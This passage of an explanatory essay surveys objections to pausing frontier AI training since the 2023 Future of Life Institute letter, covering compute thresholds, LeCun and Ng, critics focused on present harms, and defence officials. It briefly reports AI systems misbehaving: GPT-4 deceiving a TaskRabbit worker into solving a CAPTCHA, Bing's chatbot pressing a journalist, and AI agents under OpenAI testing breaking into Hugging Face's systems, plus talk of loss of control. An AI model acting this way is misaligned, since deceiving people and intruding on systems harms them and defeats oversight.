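# Objections to pausing frontier AI training, from the 2023 open letter onward

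## What the 2023 letter asked for and what counts as a pause

A pause on frontier AI is a halt to training new AI models above some level of capability, while people go on using and studying existing ones. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability of their time, and only a handful of companies build them. The idea reached the general public in March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from new technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month as its newest language model, for at least six months. Researchers, investors and officials soon objected. Later proposals, including limits on computing power, a treaty and a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds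 human ability), have met much the same objections.

### The letter

In its letter, FLI said that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks. It asked whether we should let machines fill our sources of information with propaganda, automate even the fulfilling jobs, build nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation. FLI argued that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, yet their laboratories were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It proposed developing powerful systems only once there was good reason to be confident that their effects would be positive and their risks manageable. OpenAI had written that independent review before training and a limit on the growth of computing power might become important "at some point", and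 FLI agreed but said that point had already come.

Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system meeting them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust would continue. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up dedicated regulators and introduce tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

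In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the letter's governance measures would take longer than six months and presented the pause as a way to gather political will for them. It also cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA and the 1975 Asilomar conference then drew up rules under which the research resumed and flourished.

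FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Critics could therefore object to either the voluntary pause or the legal one.

FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations; the other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, headed the list. Other signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. The heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed, as did three research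 scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. FLI's selection of prominent names includes no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. The letter is dated 22 March; a week later Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, and by 5 May FLI had counted 27,565. Pranksters added some false names to the early list, which FLI then cleaned up.

Some people signed the letter without believing in its plan. For *Why They're Worried*, two Massachusetts Institute of Technology students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), wrote to 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope that a six-month pause would happen. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons were wrong. Respondents signed to slow the AI race, to give cautious companies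 a justification for slowing down, or to get the attention of regulators and the public. The study was unreviewed coursework with a small, self-selected sample, so we cannot infer from it what most signatories thought, but it weakens any argument that treats the signatures as thousands of votes for one policy. The Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote on 30 May that there had been "no hint of a pause" at the laboratories.

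### Training compute and the GPT-4 line

A model's power, as in "more powerful than GPT-4", has no obvious unit. When asked about this, the Future of Life Institute said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for the resulting model's power, and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This total, called training compute, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication.

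An outsider can estimate it from the hardware. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, by their peak speed, and by the fraction of that peak which they reach in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model of 2020. Its developers reported about 2,500 chip-days on a processor with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilisation:

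2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2,600 times the ImageGPT figure, but labels the estimate low-precision. The letter therefore set its threshold at a model whose training compute only OpenAI knew.

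There were still good reasons to draw the line at GPT-4. *Policymaking in the Pause*, the Future of Life Institute's follow-up policy brief of April 2023, used an early Epoch estimate to put GPT-4 at roughly eight times the compute of the next largest model, Minerva, and about seventy times that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A line at GPT-4 would therefore have affected almost no one in AI. Compute is also easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because a frontier training run at that time needed thousands of specialised chips for months, and those chips came from a highly centralised supply chain.

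Training compute is an imperfect proxy, and its weaknesses matter more for a lasting rule than for a short pause. As Epoch AI uses the term, it covers only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. It also does not always rise from one model to the next. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, so a limit set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5. Training on the scale of GPT-4 is also no longer rare. In its survey of large models, Epoch AI identified 33 trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and it notes that the European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that pose "systemic risks". One of the 33, Grok-3, used more than twenty times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by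 December 2025 a single Microsoft site could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

### Five proposals that share a name

People have used the word "pause" for at least five different policies.

FLI first asked for a voluntary six-month pause, in which laboratories would choose to stop training without a law requiring it. This proposal soon had few defenders. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, reviewed a September 2023 online debate on pausing AI. The organisers found nobody to argue for the simple six-month version, although many of the participants had signed the letter. According to the essay, most people thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and that everyone would be more or less back where they started once the pause ended. A pause is unilateral when only one company or country stops.

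A **legal moratorium** is a halt that a government orders or that the parties bind themselves to by agreement, for a fixed or open term. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers might stop together when a model shows dangerous capabilities, describes four schemes that range from voluntary to legally required: developers pause under public pressure alone; they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions; they submit to a shared auditor and all stop if any model fails its tests; or the law requires the tests and the pause. Some of these schemes may break antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product.

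A **compute cap** is a legal ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model. A cap need not stop development, because companies can keep training new models below it and get more capability from the same number of operations as their methods improve. In its April 2023 brief, the Future of Life Institute recommended that governments take a milder step and make access to large amounts of compute conditional on a risk assessment.

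In a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to frontier AI training. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had written about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades. He had declined to sign the letter because he thought a six-month moratorium, though better than none, asked for too little. He expected that building an AI much smarter than people, under anything like present conditions, would kill everyone on Earth. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to reach the capabilities of 2023, he wrote, and making superhuman AI safe might take at least half as long. They would also have to succeed at the first real attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

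Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every such chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He said members should be willing to destroy by airstrike any cluster built by a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. Readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In an addendum two days later, he denied this and said he meant the risk that the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He granted that his plan was extraordinary because most treaties bind only those who sign them, and he did not expect anyone to adopt it. MIRI still holds the general position and calls on its website for delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary".

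Some proposals would prohibit development until certain conditions are met, rather than until a set date. The think tank CFG, in recommendations for the international AI summit in South Korea, proposed banning AI agents capable of long-term planning until developers know how to build them so that people can understand and fully control them. The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence has the same structure. The Future of Life Institute had moved in this direction within weeks of the 2023 letter. Its April brief described its request as a pause "until" laboratories had protocols that made their systems safe beyond reasonable doubt, and that passage no longer treated six months as the end point. Such a prohibition could last indefinitely if nobody can meet the conditions, or only a few weeks if a regulator can quickly confirm that they have been met.

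### The objections, and who made them

Critics of these proposals have relied mainly on three arguments. The enforceability objection is that nobody could monitor a pause or enforce it against those who want to continue. The lead objection is that a pause lets less careful companies or states catch up or take the lead. The demonstrated-danger objection is that development should not stop before someone has shown a concrete danger.

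An objection that defeats one kind of pause may not apply to another. *Pause For Thought* includes a version of the enforceability objection in which regulators can plausibly control supercomputers, at least domestically, but training methods grow more efficient every year and ordinary computers get faster, so a person could eventually train a dangerous model on a laptop. A government would then have to restrict all computing or give up. This is a serious problem for a halt meant to last decades, but it doesn't apply to a six-month pause in 2023, when a frontier training run took thousands of chips. In *What's in a Pause?*, the policy researcher David Manheim (2023) sensibly concluded that agreeing or disagreeing with a moratorium means little until someone states the details.

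Some signatories of the letter understood the appeal of the objection that danger should be demonstrated first. Phillip Isola, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told Struckman and Kupiec that many people take the pragmatic view that "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it", since consequences are so hard to foresee. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, thought that view was dangerous when applied to AI. Developers usually release software, see what goes wrong and revise it, which requires a second try, and he could imagine a future in which AI didn't allow one.

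Many opponents of a pause expected AI's risks to be manageable as development went on. Nora Belrose, who wrote the main case against pausing in the September 2023 debate, thought things were going fairly well in alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *Pause For Thought* quotes Manheim's review of the debate, in which he attributed most of the disagreement to different predictions and little to different values. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and he thought most pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

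Not all opponents of a pause were optimistic about AI. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whose next models the March letter would have delayed, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, compared the statement with the March letter, which had demanded a moratorium. Evidently, someone could sign the statement without wanting a moratorium. According to *Pause For Thought*, everyone involved in the September debate thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed on whether a pause was possible or would make things better. The essay put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without advanced AI would end in catastrophe or steep decline within a century at more than 50%. It was therefore open to short, carefully designed pauses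 but wary of a ban that might never end.

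## Spring 2023: researchers who saw no concrete danger

In April 2023, the machine-learning researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng held an online discussion titled "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which VentureBeat reported drew thousands of viewers. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the pause letter's first signatory. Ng had founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Both granted that AI had real problems, including bias and the concentration of power, but neither thought these were a reason to stop training larger models. Both considered an AI system escaping human control too remote a prospect to plan for. An edited machine transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, preserves the argument, though perhaps not always the exact wording.

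### The case LeCun and Ng made

LeCun favoured regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs, aircraft and cars. He saw no point in regulating research and development, because that would only reduce the knowledge people need to make technology better and safer. He called the demand for a delay "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, after which, he said, that part of the world became an intellectual backwater.

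This distinction supports his case less than it seems to. Later in the discussion, LeCun said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, because the company no longer revealed how its systems worked. But the letter wanted to stop training runs of that kind. By his own classification, a pause would mostly have halted product development, which he thought governments might reasonably regulate. His real disagreement with the letter was about when to intervene, since FLI wanted to act before a company trained a model and LeCun when it released one.

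He next argued that nobody can make a system safe before knowing what it will look like. He said you can't design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist, or a safe jet engine before anyone has invented the aeroplane. He considered it premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe until researchers had a blueprint for a system with at least a chance of reaching that level. ChatGPT and GPT-4 generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. He expected future systems to have a different design, and he expected new ideas to make them much easier to control. If he was right, safety protocols that laboratories spent six months of 2023 writing might not have applied to those systems.

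But LeCun also made confident claims about the safety of this machine that nobody had designed. He said developers could give it objectives that made it submissive, and he thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligent system would fail to give it good objectives. He argued that humans and some other social species have a desire to dominate because they live in groups, that solitary species don't have it, and that AI systems would have no reason to. These claims conflict with the seat-belt comparison, because if it is too early to say how to make a system safe, it is also too early to be confident that it will be safe.

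Both men thought human-level AI was far away. LeCun had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in every domain, probably within the next few decades, but he said they were nowhere close yet. He thought people mistook language models' fluency for intelligence. The models had learned from about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. There were still no fully self-driving cars, and no robot could clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. *Common Sense on AI*, an essay American Affairs published that spring, quotes his quip that "God-like AI" would have to wait for "Dog-like AI". Ng thought it would take 30 to 50 more years of progress to "maybe" reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. On that timescale, he couldn't see how a six-month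 pause would help.

In a letter to his readers the following week, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) wrote that a pause would slow valuable innovation and that fear of speculative risks distracted people from real ones. In the discussion, he had said that a model better than GPT-4 would improve applications in education and healthcare. He also thought developers were already making models safer. Companies had begun training models to follow instructions, which made them much less toxic than GPT-3, though they still made things up. He preferred more safety research to a pause.

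An audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun replied that if a company found real harm, as opposed to potential or imagined harm, in a small trial deployment, it should stop deploying that product, but that this would not be a reason to stop AI research. He said engineers had always worked this way. The first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts or traffic signals, and people improved the brakes and added the rest as they learned. He saw no fundamental difference between AI and earlier technologies.

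### The comparison with recombinant DNA

FLI had cited the 1970s halt to some recombinant DNA experiments as a precedent. Ng thought the biologists had been right to adopt containment rules but that the comparison with AI was wrong. The biologists were working with monkey viruses and could have created a new disease that escaped and infected people. For an AI system to escape, researchers would first have to build AGI, which would then have to outsmart billions of people who didn't want it to harm them. He considered this implausible for decades and maybe centuries. Even the most powerful government can't switch off a pathogen once it is loose, but governments could pass laws to make companies shut down their servers if an AI system caused harm.

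The history supports only part of this. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the alarm to the summer of 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put genes from the tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and he urged Berg to stop the work. As Ng said, there was a specific path to harm, but it was entirely hypothetical, since nobody had done the experiment yet. Mertz herself saw the risk that way, and Berg at first saw no real danger. Berg and other biologists later warned in print of new infectious DNA whose properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

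Ng therefore approved of restrictions that scientists had adopted before anyone had shown harm. To justify restrictions, he required a plausible path to harm that would be hard to reverse, while LeCun required harm that had already happened. By LeCun's standard, Mertz would have had no reason to abandon her experiment. They agreed about AI only because Ng thought it had no plausible path to such harm.

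FLI's version of the history also has a problem, because Asilomar is a good precedent for acting on a hypothetical danger but a poor one for expecting commercial rivals to hold back. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, before the main Asilomar conference met, and Yi finds little evidence that the rules effectively governed the commercial race that followed. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules while competing to clone the insulin gene. Commercial interests already dominated AI by 2023, and Stuart Russell, the second name on the pause letter, told Science Friday that Berg had looked back in 2008 and concluded that it is too late once such interests start to dominate.

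### Critics who were not optimists

In a postscript to his letter, Ng thanked two other critics of the pause, the linguist Emily Bender and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Neither shared his enthusiasm for the industry. They thought that AI companies were already harming people and that the open letter drew attention away from those harms.

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor replied to the letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post on their blog, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were among the main risks of AI, but said that the letter presented a speculative version of each. The letter warned of machine-made propaganda, but they thought that the difficulty lay in spreading propaganda rather than writing it. They were more worried about people trusting false output. The news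 site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. The letter also asked about automating all jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a subtler shift of power from workers to companies, and pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment and to workers who had filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour. The letter's last concern was losing control of civilisation. They thought that the pressing safety danger was someone hacking an AI assistant to steal personal data or shut down systems, which was possible with existing models.

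A pause on training new models would have fixed none of this, because the harm came from models already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the letter helped the companies by making their products sound more powerful than they were and by giving them a reason to keep their models secret. They recommended product safety and consumer protection rules suited to each application. LeCun also wanted to regulate products, though his view of the industry was very different from theirs.

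These researchers would not have agreed about whether AI could simply be switched off. According to AI Snake Oil, a four-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air, with abilities similar to GPT-3's. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that nobody could contain such models, since they were easy to copy and needed no special hardware. Ordering a company to shut down its servers would not stop a model that was on millions of laptops. LeCun expected useful models to run on phones before long. Ng's defence, that AI could be switched off, was more plausible for the largest models, which needed data centres. But a state that can find and shut down a data centre can also forbid a training run there. Ng accepted that governments could impose a pause, but objected that their intervention would be bad for competition and innovation.

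*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever-larger language models, came first in the list of research that the Future of Life Institute cited to show that AI posed "profound risks". Timnit Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied in a statement published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds". They said this language exaggerated what the systems could do and made them sound responsible for their own output, when responsibility lay with the people who built them. They listed harms that were already happening: exploited workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and a concentration of power that worsened inequality. They wanted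 the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted the people most affected, including migrants, gig workers and artists, to have a say.

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. After that May's one-sentence statement on extinction, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risk comes from the people who control it.

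The DAIR statement went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since several of the letter's governance proposals, including liability for harm, would have applied to existing systems. Its complaint about the letter's priorities was fairer, because the only thing the letter asked for "immediately" concerned models that did not exist yet.

### The signatories' answers

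In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute responded to the charge that it neglected present harms. It said that present and future harms both deserved work, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and arms control for autonomous weapons. It also gave examples of danger for readers who thought AGI was hype. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. When prompted in a test, GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. A man had also killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

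These examples show that AI could be dangerous, but they are weak evidence for this pause. A drug-design model is very different from a successor to GPT-4, and the chatbot was already available to the public. A halt to larger training runs would have affected neither. FLI's case was based on what larger models might do, and FLI admitted that it might be wrong about AGI arriving sooner than many expected.

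Bengio's reasons for signing were closer to the critics' views than the tone of the letter suggests. Shortly after signing, he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, "which would be technically wrong". He worried that people might misuse such models, especially to manipulate public opinion, and that power would collect in a few companies or countries. He did not share many of the long-term views behind the movement to prevent existential risk, and he gave more weight to the more certain harm to people alive today. Progress had surprised him, and he said he probably would not have signed a year earlier. Other signatories had similar priorities. Struckman and Kupiec found that a large majority of those they heard from did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter warned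 of.

Bengio also argued that nobody could be absolutely certain that present or future AI tools would not have catastrophic uses, but the same is true of many technologies that nobody wants to pause. Elsewhere in the same post, he gave a better rule, which was to weigh each risk by its size and probability. He offered no probabilities, so a reader who shared LeCun's low estimate could apply the rule and reject the pause.

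Russell answered the car comparison more directly. In a World Economic Forum podcast interview recorded within weeks of the letter, he said that we set speed limits and fine people who break them, rather than waiting for a driver to kill someone and then suing. He compared developing AGI without a way to control it to generating nuclear power without containment. He said Chernobyl had shown how a disaster that comes first can damage an industry, since the number of new nuclear plants commissioned each year fell about tenfold afterwards. With systems more powerful than people, he said, "once you lose control, you don't get it back", so there might be no recovery.

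He agreed with LeCun about existing systems. On Science Friday, he said that current models posed no risk of taking over the world, as far as anyone knew, and seemed limited in their ability to plan. But he thought a dangerous system might arrive sooner than he had expected a few years earlier. He had spent about ten years studying how people could keep control of such a system, and he told TIME that general-purpose AI was increasingly likely to arrive before a way to make it safe. The order mattered less with cars and seat belts because early crashes did not threaten humanity as a whole.

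Russell also thought that AI could acquire motives without evolving in a social group. Language models learn to imitate human writing, and people write to get things, such as votes or agreement. A model might pick up similar goals because they help it imitate the writing. He told the World Economic Forum that this was the natural explanation for a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept urging a journalist to leave his wife, even after he tried to change the subject, though Russell admitted that there could be other explanations. His argument for such goals, based on a transcript, is as speculative as LeCun's argument against them, based on animal behaviour. Neither researcher offered evidence from inside a model.

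The two sides drew opposite conclusions from improvements in models' behavior. Ng had cited them as a reason to carry on. Russell noted that GPT-4, by OpenAI's account, was 29% better than its predecessor at avoiding forbidden output, but said this was still far from perfect. He said OpenAI had hired people to tell the model "bad dog" or "good dog" and understood almost nothing of what went on inside it.

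### Predictions, and rules about who must prove what

Some of these disagreements were about facts, so later events can settle them. LeCun predicted in April 2023 that others would soon have products as good as OpenAI's or better. Other developers have since caught up with GPT-4, at least in scale, including Elon Musk's company xAI with Grok-3. Narayanan and Kapoor said that larger models were no longer the main source of new capabilities. The apparent drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 fits that view, although companies kept building bigger models.

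LeCun's remark that language models "can't really plan" is hard to reconcile with the events of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That break-in was still far from the escape that Ng called implausible, in which an AI system outwits everyone who tries to stop it. LeCun and Ng's forecast that human-level AI was decades away is only three and a half years old, which is too recent to judge. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a US Senate hearing in July 2023, Bengio (2023) said that he, Hinton and LeCun had already revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence.

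Other premises were rules about who should bear the burden of proof, and no experiment can show which rule is correct. LeCun placed the burden on those who feared harm. They had to find it in a trial, and then only that product would be stopped. The Future of Life Institute placed it on developers, who should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive. The *Stochastic Parrots* researchers also wanted companies to be responsible for making their tools safe, though they rejected almost everything else about the letter's argument.

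Facts can still show the drawbacks of each rule. LeCun's works well if the first serious harm is small, appears during a limited trial and can be undone. It also assumes that a model does harm only once it is a product, whereas the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. FLI's rule works well if waiting does little harm and developers can show that a system is safe before they build it. The seat-belt comparison seriously challenges that second assumption. If nobody can work out how to make a system safe before it exists, no developer could meet FLI's condition, and a pause that depended on it would never end.

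Drug regulators require companies to test a new drug on a few people before many, provide evidence at each stage, and get permission for trials as well as sales. LeCun cited drugs as an example of good regulation, but drug companies need that permission before anyone has come to harm. Ng's standard for recombinant DNA, a plausible path to harm that would be hard to reverse, allows for the same kind of caution. If both sides had adopted it, they could have argued about how plausible the path was for AI and what evidence would change their minds. These questions returned in 2024 in the dispute over compute caps.

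## Spring 2023: executives and officials who feared losing the lead

LeCun and Ng thought a pause would halt useful work for the sake of a danger they found implausible. That same spring, several executives and defence officials, many of whom said AI worried them, opposed a pause because they thought China or another rival would gain on American companies if those companies stopped.

### Schmidt and Gates

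Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, told the Australian Financial Review on 6 April that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China". By then he chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, which, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Says Industry Must Develop Guardrails for AI* (2023), works to strengthen America's competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO says AI pause would 'simply benefit China'* also quotes him as saying in the interview, "China is very smart, they know what they are doing." Schmidt did not say in either remark how far behind China was or what it could gain in six months.

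Prakash (2023) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* that Schmidt thought people might be understating the dangers of AI, because language models behaved in ways nobody understood as they grew. He also feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies released products without knowing what they were doing. He wanted the industry to meet quickly and agree on guardrails, since he thought few people in government understood the technology. But if companies are in such a race, they have much the same reasons to avoid strict guardrails as to avoid a pause. Any guardrail that delayed an American release would also give China time.

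Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, first commented publicly on the letter in Reuters' *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (2023). *'It won't solve the challenges'* (Pringle, 2023) quotes him asking who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, and why anyone should. Microsoft had put a further $10 billion into OpenAI that January, so his old company had a financial stake in whether training paused. FLI had already answered his first question by saying it meant the laboratories able to train models beyond GPT-4, which it called a very small pool. The letter did not explain how to get every country to agree.

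In May, Gates told ABC that pausing only the "good guys" would probably hurt them. If the "bad guys" got ahead, he said, they might use AI to drive cyberattacks. When ABC asked whether he could guarantee that the good guys would build the stronger systems, he replied that stopping them would guarantee they didn't. Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*, points out that who counts as a good guy is subjective. The letter had asked for a pause that included all key actors, but Gates evidently expected only the conscientious ones to comply, so he argued against a unilateral pause.

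Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google and was warning the public about AI, gave the same reason for not signing. According to Bove, he told CNN that people in China wouldn't stop if people in America did, and that it was very hard to verify whether anyone had stopped. He wanted global rules like the treaties on nuclear weapons, but thought rivals could develop AI in secret much more easily than weapons of mass destruction.

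### The Pentagon's officials

General Paul Nakasone, who led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, testified to a House subcommittee on 30 March. The trade news site MeriTalk reported that he warned against a pause and said America's advantage would weaken if companies halted development. Neither remark appears in the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Cyberspace Operations* (2024).

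Representative Matt Gaetz of Florida, who was questioning Nakasone, made the argument against a pause. Gaetz said the United States had slowed some of its space work in the 1990s, hoping to keep space uncontested, while Russia, China and Iran became more capable. He asked whether adversaries would follow the lead of American technology companies this time. Nakasone said they would keep looking to exploit AI. Gaetz then asked whether a pause could hold back American capabilities. Nakasone replied, "really haven't, haven't thought about that", and said it was a matter of policy. When Gaetz pressed him on who was ahead, Nakasone said the United States was, citing "discussions with experts", and called its position "tenuous".

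John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer, opposed a pause. "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas," he told a conference in Baltimore on 3 May, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO*. He also wanted some caution, urging officials to "be smart about how we come at this" and not to "just drink the Kool-Aid", as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development*.

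Craig Martell, the department's chief digital and AI officer, went further at the same event, saying that stopping for six months would lose America its leadership. He was also "scared to death" of generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, though for a different reason from Hinton's. He feared that people would trust fluent systems that did not reason and that nobody had properly checked. Martell asked his audience to think about where things had stood six months earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His point was presumably that a great deal can happen in half a year. But that is evidence of how fast the leading companies were moving, not of how quickly a rival could have caught up with them.

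### The Senate hearing of 19 April

The Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held the fullest official discussion of the letter that spring, at a hearing on how AI could improve military operations. None of the three witnesses favoured the pause. Jason Matheny was president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, urged the Pentagon to buy much more commercial AI. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, wanted more spending on protecting weapons systems.

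Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota raised the letter at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He said he saw a greater risk in pausing while "near-peer competitors leap ahead of us". He asked whether anyone could expect them to take a break, and what would happen if they continued while America slowed down and Congress worked on policy.

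Matheny thought it would be "close to impossible" to broker a verifiable international pause. He also doubted that the United States would know how to use the time, or could use it in a way that let democracies lead on norms and standards. He pointed instead to the US export controls on AI chips introduced in October 2022, which could at least delay China's access to high-performance computing.

Sankar asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from having given the adversary an advantage. The challenge was fair, because FLI conceded that its governance measures would take longer than six months. He worried more about what kind of AI might become the world's standard. China had said that generative models must display socialist characteristics and not enable the overthrow of the state, and Sankar wanted a democratic alternative to prevail.

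Lospinoso called a pause impracticable. He said adversaries would carry on and the United States would end up "ceding or abdicating leadership on ethics and norms" and falling behind in cybersecurity and military uses. Later in the hearing, however, he described any lead in models as temporary, because algorithms appear in academic papers and doctoral theses, and guarding models only delays the spread of that knowledge. He thought America's lasting advantage would be its data, which a pause on training would not have given up.

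By the second round of questions, Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri had concluded that "there is not going to be a pause" and that America could only choose whether to lead.

### What the witnesses wanted instead

All three witnesses thought a pause was neither feasible nor militarily advisable, as the trade publication Defense Daily reported, but they were not asking for unrestricted development. Sankar said he would welcome regulation and wanted model makers to test their systems continuously. Lospinoso wanted developers to fix security weaknesses before deploying AI widely, to avoid repeating the mistakes made with the internet. Senator Joe Manchin, the chairman, asked the witnesses to send proposals within 30 to 60 days so that the subcommittee could start considering legislation.

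Matheny made the most detailed proposals. He wanted a licensing system covering models and the computing power used to build them, and a rule against freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability. Companies would have to report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models to the government under the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over industry for national defence. Cloud providers would check customers' identities before letting them train large models. He also proposed research into controls embedded in chips to stop anyone building large models without safeguards.

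Much of what Matheny proposed resembles the governance measures in the pause letter. His proposals would also make a pause easier to enforce, at least within the United States, because a government that knows about every large training run can tell whether one is still going on. He doubted whether other countries could be checked, a problem that the treaty drafts of late 2025 and 2026 took up again.

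Matheny was also especially worried about someone using AI to develop cyberweapons and bioweapons against which there was no reliable defence. He thought they would most likely use a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology and chips. He said the "strongest argument for a pause" was that American laboratories needed to improve their cybersecurity so that adversaries were less likely to steal their models.

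If a rival can steal the newest American model, training a more powerful one may strengthen the rival too, and the United States pays for the work. In that case, a pause used to secure the laboratories could have protected the American lead. Matheny didn't draw this conclusion. He wanted security requirements in government contracts, which would not by themselves have stopped training.

### Three claims inside the lead objection

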